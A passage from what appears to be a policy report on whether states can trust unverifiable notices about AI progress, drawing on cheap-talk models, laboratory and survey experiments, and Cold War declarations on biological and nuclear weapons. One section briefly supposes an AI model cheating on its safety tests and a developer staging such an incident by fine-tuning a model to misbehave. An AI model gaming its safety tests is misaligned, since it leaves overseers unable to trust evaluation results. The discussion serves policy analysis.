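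Khrushchev's boast is close to an uncheckable notice, and it is a reason not to exaggerate one's strength. But the boast alone may have changed little, because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month, and the US Air Force had already estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead.

Secrecy can also do harm in these races. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that have agreed to slow down together but see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Prompt notices of internal progress would shorten the delay if the rival could rely on them, but a company that was breaking the agreement would not send them.

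### Third parties that provoke

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add a third party to the arms race in which messages alone between two governments could prevent disaster. This provocateur belongs to one of the two countries and knows how reluctant its own government is to arm. It wants that government to arm and the rival not to, but it can only make public statements, which the rival also hears.

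A provocation makes the rival more aggressive, so it helps the provocateur only if it also leads the provocateur's own government to arm. The provocateur stays silent if its government would arm anyway, or would not arm whatever the provocateur said. A rival that hears a provocation therefore knows that the other government is nervous and about to arm. The rival arms too, unless its cost of arming is so high that it never would. The nervous government expects this and arms out of fear.

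Silence is alarming as well. The rival infers from it that the other government is not one of the nervous ones, which would have held back if nobody had provoked them. The government must therefore be one of the most peaceful or one of the most aggressive.

The effect can be large. In the earlier example, costs of arming ranged up to 1.25, one government in five would never arm, and only about 0.09% of governments armed, so both sides held back in 99.8% of pairs. If both governments heed a provocateur, that share falls to 23%. The provocateur speaks in 36% of cases, and even when it is silent, the rival sees a 44% chance that the other government will arm.

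Both governments would be better off if they both ignored the provocateur, and in this example that is also an equilibrium. But neither gains by being the only one to ignore it. Baliga and Sjöström show that the peaceful outcome can disappear if a leader wins enough popularity by responding toughly to a provocation. But the provocateur has no influence if each side would back down when the other arms.

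A company that tells investors it is close to a breakthrough, while its government tries to reassure a rival, only partly resembles this provocateur. Like the provocateur, it speaks in public and the rival is listening. But a company that wants investors' money will boast whether its government is nervous, aggressive or peaceful, so the rival learns nothing from the boast about what that government will do, and the mechanism fails. The rival may still learn something about capability, which the race models address.

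The resemblance is closer if a company gains from the race, for instance through defence contracts, and saves its most alarming claims for when its government is hesitating. A rival that suspected this would learn more from the timing of a claim than from its content.

The government would not help much by explaining that the company speaks only for itself. In the model, everyone already knows that the provocateur is acting alone, and it succeeds anyway. Baliga and Sjöström say it is not known how far the two governments could defeat a provocation by exchanging messages of their own, which would be the purpose of a reassuring notice.

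### Warnings that look like tricks

A developer that catches one of its models cheating on its safety tests in a sophisticated way might want to warn foreign developers to take more care. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that others who cannot verify such a warning may take it as an attempt to trick them into excessive caution.

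The more suspicious the rival is, the less the warning achieves. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the sender's models have behaved this way. An honest government would report such behaviour 90% of the time and never invent it, while a scheming one would send the warning whether or not the behaviour had occurred. If the rival sees a 50% chance that the sender is scheming, the warning raises its estimate from 20% to only 32%, compared with 69% if it sees a 10% chance.

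Even 32% may be enough to justify precautions that take little effort. If the sender describes its test, the rival could run it on its own models and would no longer have to take the sender's word about the danger to itself. A schemer would want the rival to pause its training, but the rival would be much less likely to do that. A warning is therefore more useful with a test that others can repeat than with a request to slow down.

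As a remedy, Aarne and Petrie propose building a tamper-resistant processor into AI chips to produce verifiable statements about what each chip has done. A developer could then prove what happened during training or testing without revealing much else. This would work only if rival states trusted the hardware, and it would not cover data centres that lack it. If only the test were recorded, the sender could still stage an incident by first using chips that keep no record to fine-tune the model to misbehave.

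## Experiments on promises, warnings and assurances

In cheap-talk models, a sender lies whenever lying is to their advantage, and a receiver who knows this discounts the message. Experimenters have tested whether people behave this way by paying them to play the games or asking them to judge hypothetical leaders. Many players told the truth when a lie might have earned them more, and many listeners trusted messages more than they should have. The players were students, and the people judging leaders were members of the American public. Neither the games nor the scenarios involved AI.

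### Promises about a choice still to come

Most of the laboratory games resemble Aumann's, in which two players earn the most if both hold back, but a player who holds back alone earns little or nothing. The students who played them chose between neutral labels such as "A" and "B", with no wording that suggested weapons or races.

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) used a version in which pressing ahead earned 800 points whatever the other player did. Holding back earned 1,000 points if both players did it and nothing otherwise. A player who planned to press ahead gained nothing from a false promise to hold back, so Aumann's objection did not apply. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pair reached the better outcome without messages. When one player could announce a plan, 53% of pairs reached it, and when both could, 90% did.

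Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the objection directly with 160 students at the University of Manchester. The students earned £8.20 on average in less than an hour, when local bar work paid about £4 an hour. They played ten rounds by computer, each against a new opponent. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" and saw each other's answer.

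Some sessions used the payoffs of Cooper and colleagues, under which a player could not gain by lying. In the others, pressing ahead earned 900 points if the opponent held back and 700 if not, so even a player who planned to press ahead wanted the opponent to hold back. Under both sets of payoffs, players promised to hold back in more than 80% of announcements. When both players had promised this, both kept their word 137 times out of 148 under the first set of payoffs and 32 times out of 130 under the second.

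Promises that people only half believe can leave them slightly worse off than no messages. When players could gain by lying, messages raised the share of pairs in which both held back from 5.5% to 18.5%, but also raised the share in which only one did from 27% to 47%. A player's chance of holding back alone, and earning nothing, therefore rose from 13.5% to 23.5%. These figures imply that the average player earned about 649 points a round without messages and 638 with them.

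Charness got much more hopeful results in Barcelona, with 252 students who earned about $10 each. In each pair, one player marked a plan on a paper form, the experimenter passed it to the other player, and then both made their choices. Partners changed at random over ten rounds and stayed anonymous. Charness used three sets of payoffs, one of which was Aumann's multiplied by ten. Senders promised to hold back 95% of the time and kept 94% of those promises.

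| Experiment | Who announced a plan | Could a lie pay? | Both held back, no messages | Both held back, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both players | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | One player | Yes | 16% | 86% |

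The gap between 18.5% and 86% is hard to explain. Payoffs are not the reason, because 84% of pairs held back when Charness used the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona. Charness suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, that people may take a handwritten promise more seriously than a computer message, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other. If the last explanation is right, promises work where people already expect them to, and two rival governments may not have that expectation.

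Honest messages do not guarantee restraint either. In two further sessions, Clark and colleagues used payoffs that gave every player a reason to tell the truth. Players earned 900 points each if both pressed ahead, compared with 1,000 each for mutual restraint. Only 48.5% of announcements promised restraint. Pairs that agreed to press ahead did so 21 times out of 22, and pairs that agreed to hold back did so 18 times out of 25. Governments that see only a small gain from mutual restraint might likewise honestly notify each other that they are pressing ahead.

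Charness also had students in Barcelona play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by pressing ahead, whatever the other does. Senders promised in writing to hold back 71 times out of 90, and kept 7 of those promises. Receivers held back after only 6 of the 71.

Communication usually raises cooperation in experiments on such dilemmas, but the players can often do more than mark one of two letters on a form for a stranger. Charness cites a 1977 experiment in which Dawes and colleagues found that personal communication made people contribute significantly more to a shared good. Charness imagines a scale from computer signals through written messages and speech to face-to-face meetings, and suggests that sharper conflicts of interest may need the more personal kinds. By that reasoning, regular talks between officials might achieve more than forms sent over a hotline. But officials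 answer to rival governments, unlike students who meet face to face in an experiment, so the effect may not carry over.

### Statements about a choice already made

Charness had 36 students in Barcelona play a game in which the sender decided before writing a message, like a government denying a fine-tuning run. The receivers knew the order. Both players held back in 38% of pairs, compared with 88% in the same game when the message came before the decision and 13% when there were no messages.

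It is uncertain whether these messages helped. The students played in six separate groups of six, and if each group counts as one observation, the results with and without messages do not differ significantly. Less cautious tests, which treat individual choices as independent, suggest a small benefit.

The counts give a rough estimate of how much a claim of restraint should reassure someone. Senders who had held back said so 84 times out of 85 (*r* = 99%), while senders who had pressed ahead claimed to have held back 63 times out of 95 (*e* = 66%). By Bayes' rule, the claim multiplied the odds that the sender had held back by about 1.5, raising the probability from 47% to 57%.

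Under these payoffs, holding back made sense only if a receiver was more than 83% sure, yet receivers held back after 56% of the claims. Based on the averages for all six groups, a receiver could expect to earn about 56 pesetas by trusting a claim and about 76 by distrusting it, a difference of about 13 US cents. Many receivers therefore trusted claims more than their earnings could justify.

The groups differed widely, which the averages hide. In one group, every sender claimed to have held back, every claim was true and every receiver trusted it. In another, players on either side held back only 3 times out of 46 after a claim of restraint, so the claim was almost worthless. After ten rounds, two groups nearly always held back, two hardly ever did and two were still mixed. All six groups had the same rules, payoffs and words, so the differences probably came from what players had come to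 expect of a message, as they would with "Hawk" and "Dove".

Some senders were also more honest than the theory predicts. A sender who had pressed ahead earned 80 pesetas if the receiver held back and 70 if not, and so had a reason to claim restraint. In theory, all 95 such senders would do so, but 32 admitted pressing ahead. Of the 33 players who claimed to have pressed ahead, only one had held back. This is some evidence for trusting alarming notices more than reassuring ones.

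In Charness's other games, senders were less honest when lying paid more. Under Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, where senders had nothing to gain from lying, 20 of the 23 who pressed ahead had announced it. In the prisoner's dilemma, where deceiving the receiver was worth 50 pesetas instead of 10, only 17 of 81 had. The numbers are small and the rules differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that honesty declines as the reward for lying grows. If it does, 32 out of 95 overestimates how honest governments would be, because a successful lie in that game was worth only about 7 US cents.

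### An arms race in the laboratory

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's arms race with 160 students at the University of Birmingham. The students played once, against an anonymous opponent, for 50 pence a point. A computer privately made each student one of three types. The label for arming was simply "Option X". These are the points each type could earn:

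| Type of player | Share of players | Both arm | Only this player arms | Only the opponent arms | Neither arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 11 | 16 | 3 | 14 |
| Fairly aggressive | 40% | 8.9 | 13.9 | 3 | 14 |
| Normal | 50% | 5 or 6 | 10 or 11 | 3 | 14 |

Aggressive players earned more by arming whatever their opponents did. Fairly aggressive players earned only a tenth of a point more from mutual restraint than from arming alone, so they should have armed unless they were more than 98% sure that the opponent would not arm. Khan gave normal players the lower pair of figures in some sessions and the higher pair in others. The higher figures were meant to satisfy the multiplier condition.

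Without messages, 22 of 40 students armed under the lower figures and 26 of 40 under the higher ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When students could write to each other freely for a limited time before choosing, only 3 of 40 armed under each set of figures. Students who expected their opponents to arm were also significantly more likely to arm themselves, which fits the model, where fear drives the arms race.

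The theory predicts that all 40 students would arm under the higher figures if they could not talk. Khan suggests that the students may not have followed the long chain of reasoning behind this prediction, which requires each player to consider what others think about others. Another possible explanation lies in the payoffs. Suppose that the aggressive and fairly aggressive players, half of the total, all arm and the normal ones all hold back. A normal player then earns 8.5 points on average from either choice. Holding back is therefore still reasonable for a normal player, and the prediction that everyone arms depends on a tie between the two choices.

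Talk worked, but Baliga and Sjöström's code is unlikely to be the reason. With Khan's payoffs, a fairly aggressive player who said "Hawk", as the code requires, would lose an average of 3.06 points compared with mutual restraint, because both sides would arm in the 60% of cases where the opponent said "Dove". A fairly aggressive player who said "Dove" and then armed would lose only 2.6 points on average. These players would therefore do better to deceive, and the code would collapse.

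On average, 20 of every 40 students would have been aggressive or fairly aggressive, so most students in those two groups must have held back after talking. A fairly aggressive student gave up less than 20 pence by holding back, because so few opponents armed. The students may have promised each other restraint and kept their word, as most did in Barcelona when they spoke before choosing. That is encouraging for pledges, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the temptation were larger. Free conversations are also a poor guide to official notices, which tend to follow a set form. Khan proposes testing fixed messages in later experiments.

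Khan also tested the provocateur from Baliga and Sjöström's later model by having a third participant recommend an action to players in a similar arms race. In some versions, more players armed after hearing a recommendation than without one, but none of the differences was statistically significant. One of Khan's explanations is that the players ignored the recommendations. If so, an outsider who stirs up trouble may be easier to ignore than the model's more pessimistic equilibrium suggests.

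### A sender's words and a sender's record

The Barcelona receivers had only the message and their general experience of other students to judge by. Feltovich, an economist at the University of Aberdeen, compared the two kinds of evidence in a trust game, where an investor decides whether to hand money to an allocator, who can share the returns or keep everything. If both players care only about money, the allocator would keep it all, and the investor, foreseeing this, would invest nothing.

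Some investors received a message from the allocator before deciding, some saw the allocator's previous decision, and some got both. In theory, none of these changes should matter. Seeing the previous decision raised cooperation substantially, but messages had little effect.

This result is discouraging for notices of events a rival cannot check. Feltovich's investors saw how the allocator had behaved in the same situation they were about to enter, but a rival has no such record.

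Receivers may also doubt a sender who pays to be believed. In a 2016 experiment by Quek, described in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026), players who were more willing to fight were also more likely to pay extra costs to show it, as the theory predicts. But receivers did not find their threats more credible as a result. Quek's later survey experiments on the four kinds of cost mostly gave similar results when the costs were low.

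Receivers may be slow to respond because they already have a view of the sender. Takei and colleagues cite a 2014 study by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that experienced leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. Such suspicion could lower a rival's starting belief and also lead the rival to overestimate how often exploitative states send reassuring notices.

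### Whether the public punishes a broken promise

Survey researchers have looked for audience costs by describing imaginary crises to members of the public and changing one detail at a time. Many build on a 2007 experiment by political scientist Michael Tomz, in which citizens judged a leader who had escalated a crisis and then backed down.

Americans seem fairly consistent in penalizing leaders for empty threats. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment conducted during the 2016 presidential transition, when partisan feeling ran high. Republicans and Democrats penalized Donald Trump equally for inconsistency. Snyder and Borghard doubted that rivals expect this penalty, and Takei and colleagues tested whether they do.

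In October 2025, Takei and colleagues asked 1,404 American adults to imagine a dispute in 2035 over a US military base. An unnamed country wanted the base removed from a neighbouring state. Its leader either threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, or made no threat and did nothing. After the empty threat, respondents were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think the leader's own people would approve. The drop was about the same whether the country was a democracy (27.1 points) or a dictatorship (30.0 points).

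Respondents also judged how likely an attack was before they learned that none had followed. The threat raised the share who expected an attack by 21.8 percentage points when a democracy made it and 23.7 when a dictatorship did. These results go against the view that only democratic leaders can tie their hands. They do not settle Snyder and Borghard's objection, which concerns how authoritarian officials read American politics, because the respondents were American adults judging another country.

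Notices about AI would mostly contain assurances, and the evidence on these is weaker. In an experiment reported in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved when a president broke a promise to stay out of a conflict. Quek found the same in a similar experiment in 2017, but Takei and Paolino did not when they repeated the work of Levy and colleagues. Their results, published in 2023, suggest that the disapproval may depend on the time and the circumstances.

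Foreign audiences may be a better source of punishment. In 2021, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro published a survey experiment, run in the United States, about the dispute between China and Japan over the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands. Respondents who learned that China had broken commitments in another dispute rated its assurances about 0.3 points less credible on a five-point scale. Patell and Guest rely on this result when they argue that a reputation for restraint would make American assurances about powerful AI more credible. But the description of China's broken commitments also made its past behaviour sound more aggressive, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression rather than the broken commitments.

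A survey experiment in May 2024 separated the effect of a broken promise from the effect of the aggressive act itself. In it, 1,515 American adults read a scenario in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also learned that the build-up broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in future.

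The broken promise lowered China's rating by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of respondents who said they would probably believe China fell by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by 0.16 points, and the corresponding share fell by 5 percentage points, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Americans thus judged a rival two to three times more harshly than an ally for what was described as much the same offence.

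That leniency is another reason to doubt that allies would punish a state for breaking a promise to a shared rival, for example if the United States broke a pledge to China about fine-tuning. Americans already judge China harshly, but China may not care much about their judgement.

The penalty was also narrow. The same respondents rated their support for the policy change, their willingness to work with the government concerned, and their trust in that government and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant fall, and willingness to work with the government did not fall significantly for either country. A state caught in a false notice might therefore lose some credibility but little trade or cooperation, and a loss that limited would deter only small lies.

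### Small prizes and certain discovery

Members of the public may judge promises, warnings and assurances differently from the officials who would read a notice, but the difference could be small. Takei and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kertzer and colleagues that compared Americans with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, who had experience of foreign policy decisions. The two groups largely agreed on what makes a country look determined to fight. It is less clear that they would agree on what makes a country look honest, since officials know how often governments mislead each other.

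Students in a laboratory also differ from a government in that each student decides alone. A government's notice passes through ministries, intelligence agencies and perhaps a company, any of which might object to a lie or leave out an awkward fact. The experiments do not show which of the two would happen more often.

The size of the prize matters more. Khan's students played for at most £8, and a false claim in Charness's sessions could gain its sender a few cents. The reputation models predict that people will resist small lies and tell large ones, so the experiments have mostly tested the prediction about small lies. Even stakes a hundred times higher would be far from those of a decision about military advantage. The prisoner's dilemma results are probably a better guide to such a decision than the 86% success rate, because nearly everyone in those experiments broke a promise as soon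 as doing so was clearly profitable.

The experiments differ most from AI notifications in how much the participants found out. Clark's students saw their opponents' choices after every round, Charness's could work them out from their earnings, and Khan's learned their opponents' types and choices at the end. Survey respondents were told plainly that a threat was empty or that a build-up broke a promise. The probability of exposure was effectively 100% in every case, while for an algorithmic advance or a fine-tuning run it may be very low.

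The certainty of discovery could have biased the results in either direction. In the games with ten rounds, receivers always found out, so they learned which messages to distrust, and in two of Charness's groups trust collapsed. Receivers who never found out might have kept trusting, and senders might have kept profiting from it. But discovery may also have kept some senders honest, since people may dislike being seen to lie, even by a stranger who doesn't know their name. Without it, more of the 95 senders who had pressed ahead might have denied doing so. A claim of restraint would then have been even weaker evidence than the small rise from 47% to 57% implies.

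With small changes, Charness's design would measure how much of the honesty in the laboratory depends on the truth coming out. Senders would again choose first and then describe their choice. The experimenter would pay each person a single total at the end, so that receivers could not work out who had deceived them in any given round. Some groups would learn the truth about one message in twenty, to imitate the occasional defector or leak. The experimenter would then compare these groups with the original ones.

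## What happened when states made declarations nobody could verify

Governments have far more to gain from lying than students in a laboratory do, and often a better chance of getting away with it. In the last decade of the Cold War, Soviet and American leaders made several important statements that their rivals could not check. Defectors, archives and later governments have since revealed a good deal about which statements were true.

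### Soviet returns on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it that year and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to send one another information every year, starting in October 1987. Each government was to list its laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and its centres for permitted work, such as developing vaccines, and to report unusual outbreaks of disease.

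The Soviet Union never admitted in its declarations to having a biological weapons programme, although it was running the largest one in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that the government presented as a civilian producer of vaccines and drugs.

Other countries knew about some of the buildings, but equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Their best clue was a 1979 anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, where the army had a biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented that explanation in the United States, and some American scientists found it plausible.

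The US government had accused Moscow of breaking the treaty years before the first return, and the returns did not change its mind. Independent experts were more generous. A paper in the newsletter of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 1991) credited the United States and the Soviet Union with "leading constructive roles" in reaching the 1986 agreements and predicted that both would play the same roles again that September. So the Soviet Union earned some goodwill by taking part in the information exchange while hiding the most important fact.

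The truth came out through people such as Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders raised it privately with Gorbachev. Soviet officials went on denying it, even when they let American and British visitors into four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted the violation early in 1992 and banned the work in April. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of documents, lists a headline from the newspaper *Izvestiya* that month to the effect that the ban meant the work had been under way.

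Secrets had also been leaking inside the programme. According to a paper for the National Defense University, Biopreparat scientists learned about plans from military colleagues, who let things slip at work or while relaxing. The paper's author and a co-author later reconstructed much of the history from interviews, scientists' autobiographies and articles by Russian reporters.

The Soviet biological weapons programme expanded in the early 1970s, and the first senior insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected about sixteen years later. This very roughly suggests a 6% risk of exposure a year, close to the 5% in the reputation models. But the programme employed tens of thousands of people. If the risk is proportional to the number of people who know, a project with a hundredth of the staff would run a risk of 0.06% a year, and a team that develops a training method on eight chips would be smaller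 still. Even the 6% is probably too high for secret programmes in general, because it leaves out those that no insider ever exposed.

Western governments had good reason to believe Yeltsin's admission, which embarrassed his own country and matched what Pasechnik had told them. But it won Russia little trust. In September 1992 Russian officials invited American and British representatives to tour a facility in northwest Russia immediately. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that they declined, saying they needed time to prepare. A US official also dismissed a reciprocal gesture, on the grounds that Russia had to deal with the legacy of a 20-year violation and the United States had complied throughout. The visits that followed lapsed within a few years, before any foreigner had entered the Russian military's biological laboratories. Russia now denies having any illegal programme, but the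 US State Department concluded in 2021 that it has one.

A true declaration did no better. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States ended its offensive programme. But Milton Leitenberg told a congressional committee in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the offensive programme was secretly continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception stopped by mid-year.

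Leitenberg found nothing in Soviet Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 to show whether the deception had affected Soviet policy. But Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991. Nixon's honest statement had still not convinced one of the people it most needed to convince 22 years later. A foreign ministry's honest AI notices could fail in the same way if its own intelligence services are spreading rumours about the same laboratories.

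The treaty's members improved the forms in September 1991 by adding one that asked directly about offensive programmes since 1946. Russia's first answer, in 1992, admitted to an offensive programme, although the United States considered the answer incomplete. On the older forms, a government could conceal a programme by leaving it out. A direct question forces it to choose between an admission and a written lie, which a later government may have to explain. An agreement on AI notices could likewise require a yes-or-no answer about particular kinds of training.

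### The American and Soviet cuts of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts to America's short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and in January 1992 Bush and Yeltsin announced further steps. These statements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, calls them "reciprocal unilateral commitments", meaning that they were politically but not legally binding, and neither side could verify them.

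The main pledges on short-range weapons were these:

| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and missile warheads of ground forces | Bring home from abroad and destroy | Destroy |
| Weapons on ships and attack submarines | Bring ashore and destroy many of them | Bring ashore and destroy a third |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | Not covered | Move to central storage and destroy half |
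| Bombs for land-based air forces | Not covered | Destroy half |

Each side could see some of this happening. Host governments knew when the weapons left, and large convoys and trains are hard to hide. But satellite images cannot show whether a bunker is full or empty, and neither side let the other watch it dismantle warheads. Sokov and Potter point out in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that Gorbachev had offered to negotiate a legally binding and verifiable treaty on these weapons. The United States was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union fell apart soon afterwards.

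Bush and his advisers contacted other leaders shortly before the speech, too late to consult them in detail, but the first reactions were friendly. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, writes that Yeltsin and the leaders of France and Germany welcomed the plan without qualification. Gorbachev was positive but somewhat cautious, and he let Bush publicly express optimism about the Soviet response.

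Large cuts followed the initiatives. The US nuclear stockpile fell by 50% between 1990 and 1994, which Koch calls the largest numerical reduction in so short a time in American history. Pentagon figures released in 2010 show a fall from 21,392 warheads to 10,979, although other decisions also contributed. Klotz, Koch and Miller (2011), in *Unfinished Business*, credit the initiatives with taking thousands of weapons out of service on both sides, and in some cases eliminating them, without an arms control treaty.

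Russia has never published a comparable set of figures. In 2000 its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that Russia had nearly finished destroying its ground forces' warheads. But in 2004 a senior American arms control official said publicly that Russia had not fully kept its commitments on those weapons. Russia replied that it had made the cuts as a gesture of goodwill and was under no obligation. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that all the Soviet weapons reportedly reached Russian soil, but that the United States still alleges that Russia has not met all its pledges to destroy weapons.

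Nobody outside Russia can settle the dispute. American estimates of Russia's present stock range from 1,000 to 2,000 warheads, even though the United States has satellites and decades of practice at making them. It is also unclear how much of the shortfall was deception. Russia's conventional forces weakened badly in the 1990s, and the government may have intended to destroy the warheads and then decided that it needed them. The pledges set few dates or numbers that would have made such a change obvious.

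The disagreement affected later diplomacy, but it was not the only obstacle. Russia also objects to the American bombs that remain in Europe, which the initiatives did not cover. The two governments have not negotiated further reductions or openness about these weapons since the early 1990s. About a decade after the initiatives, Zarimpas wrote in *Tactical nuclear weapons* that they had raised hopes of quickly eliminating such weapons, but that thousands remained and concern was growing that governments would rely on them more. Sokov, in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons (TNW)*, calls the 1991 declarations an informal regime and tactical nuclear weapons the category that arms control agreements regulate least.

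### The Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first

On 15 June 1982, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko read the UN General Assembly a message from the country's leader, Leonid Brezhnev, pledging that the Soviet Union would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. The pledge took effect immediately. NATO had nothing to check, because the pledge concerned a decision that might never arise.

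NATO governments did not make the same pledge. They believed the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had stronger conventional forces, and they kept the option of using nuclear weapons first if they were losing a war. At a summit in Bonn five days earlier, they had made a broader promise to use none of their weapons except in response to an attack.

Both sides paid more attention to military exercises than to promises. In exercises that the CIA (1978) described, tension rose, NATO generally attacked first, and the two sides fought with conventional weapons for a few days. The CIA also complained that others underestimated how willing the Soviet Union was to use nuclear weapons in Europe. The Institute for Defense Analyses later found "clear and consistent evidence" in Soviet exercises that the Soviet Union intended to use nuclear weapons first and on a large scale. Some American analysts persuaded themselves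 that it would not do this in a real war. Soviet planners also studied NATO's exercises and concluded that a war in Europe would quickly become nuclear.

The Soviet Union probably gave up little by making the pledge. The CIA studied how Warsaw Pact officers expected a nuclear war to begin, and judged that they thought their side had the advantage in conventional forces and could win without using nuclear weapons first. Any government in that position, restrained or exploitative, would gladly promise not to use them first, because the same promise from NATO would constrain NATO more. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, *r* and *e* were about equal, so NATO was right not to change its estimate.

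The CIA also judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use for only two reasons, to avoid general defeat or to pre-empt a large NATO nuclear strike. Warsaw Pact theorists took only pre-emption seriously. Pre-emption counts as first use, so Soviet leaders could have made the pledge sincerely, as a promise not to start a nuclear war, and still have broken it if they became convinced that NATO was about to start one.

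The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published a previously secret speech by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB. Andropov said the KGB's main objective from 1981 was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Other documents in the same release confirm that senior Soviet officials, to varying degrees, feared a Western first strike in 1983 under cover of a NATO exercise. NATO had no such plan, and its leaders had said in Bonn that they would not attack first. NATO's assurance was true and the Soviet Union's was doubtful, but neither convinced the other side's leaders.

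The archives of former Warsaw Pact members later supported NATO's scepticism. The Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives*, a press account of declassified planning papers, describes detailed plans for preventive or pre-emptive nuclear war against Western Europe. By its account, Moscow changed its approach only in 1986, four years after the pledge. That year the Polish leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, told his Soviet counterpart that nobody should expect to be drinking coffee in Paris five or six days into a nuclear war. Planning papers show what armies prepared for, but political leaders might have refused to give the order. Moscow's archives, which could show what those leaders intended, remain largely closed.

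In November 1993, Russia formally dropped the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, after its conventional forces had declined and it could no longer expect to win a large war without nuclear weapons. The timing suggests that Moscow had made the pledge because its armies were strong. Dropping it did little further damage, because NATO had never relied on it.

Soviet words may have mattered less to American intelligence agencies than to political leaders. Yarhi-Milo compared several explanations of how both groups judged Soviet intentions, including that they look at actions that require sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding organisation. Leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies relied mainly on counts of weapons. By analogy, a rival's analysts would judge an AI programme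 by its chips and data centres, whatever its government said in its notices, and a notice might influence a leader more if it came up in a face-to-face conversation.

### Why the cuts achieved more than the returns

The American and Soviet governments made their 1991 pledges about weapons they had largely stopped wanting. The shells and missiles the US Army kept in Germany had such short ranges that, after German unification in 1990, most would have landed on German soil or in countries that were becoming friendly. Soviet leaders worried about losing control of warheads scattered across republics that were breaking away. Sokov and Potter add that Gorbachev hoped to save money and improve his standing with Bush.

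This lowered the trust each side needed. Suppose Soviet cheating would have left the United States worse off by 1 and Soviet compliance would have left it better off by 3. By the threshold formula used earlier, Bush would have needed to be only 25% sure that Moscow would comply, compared with 70% in the first example. He announced the American cuts before Moscow had promised anything, so he may have been willing to act with even less confidence.

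The incentive to lie was also much weaker. A secret biological arsenal was most valuable if other countries had given theirs up and believed that Moscow had as well. Hiding some old artillery shells offered no comparable advantage in 1991. The American complaints concern a later period, when Russia had more reason to value short-range weapons.

Bush and Gorbachev also made their declarations publicly, and thousands of soldiers and sailors had to carry out their orders. Only governments received the biological returns, so the public and most Soviet scientists could not compare them with what they knew.

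Russia seems to have carried out the part of the initiatives that outsiders could observe, the withdrawal of weapons from bases, ships and other republics. The disputes concern the destruction of warheads, which outsiders could not observe. Outside observation may have encouraged Russia to complete the withdrawals, but governments also had a strong reason of their own to do so, because they feared theft and accidents.

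An AI pledge could work like the initiatives if both sides were ready to give up the same activity and neither would suffer much if the other cheated. For example, both might stop fine-tuning models for attacks on hospital networks, which neither has much reason to do. Such a pledge would reveal little about whether its sender was restrained, since an exploitative government would have just as little use for the activity. But the activity might still stop, as most of the deployments did in 1991. Denying a training run that could decide the race would be much more like the biological returns.

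### Do states caught bluffing lose their credibility?

In Sartori's model, states stay honest in small disputes so that rivals will believe them in larger ones. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy*, Sartori tests this idea on a statistical record of past disputes and on China's attempt to keep American troops out of North Korea in 1950. In early October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through India's ambassador that China would intervene if American forces crossed into the North. American officials dismissed this as a bluff, the troops advanced, and China entered the war. Sartori traces the disbelief partly to earlier threats over Taiwan that China had not carried out.

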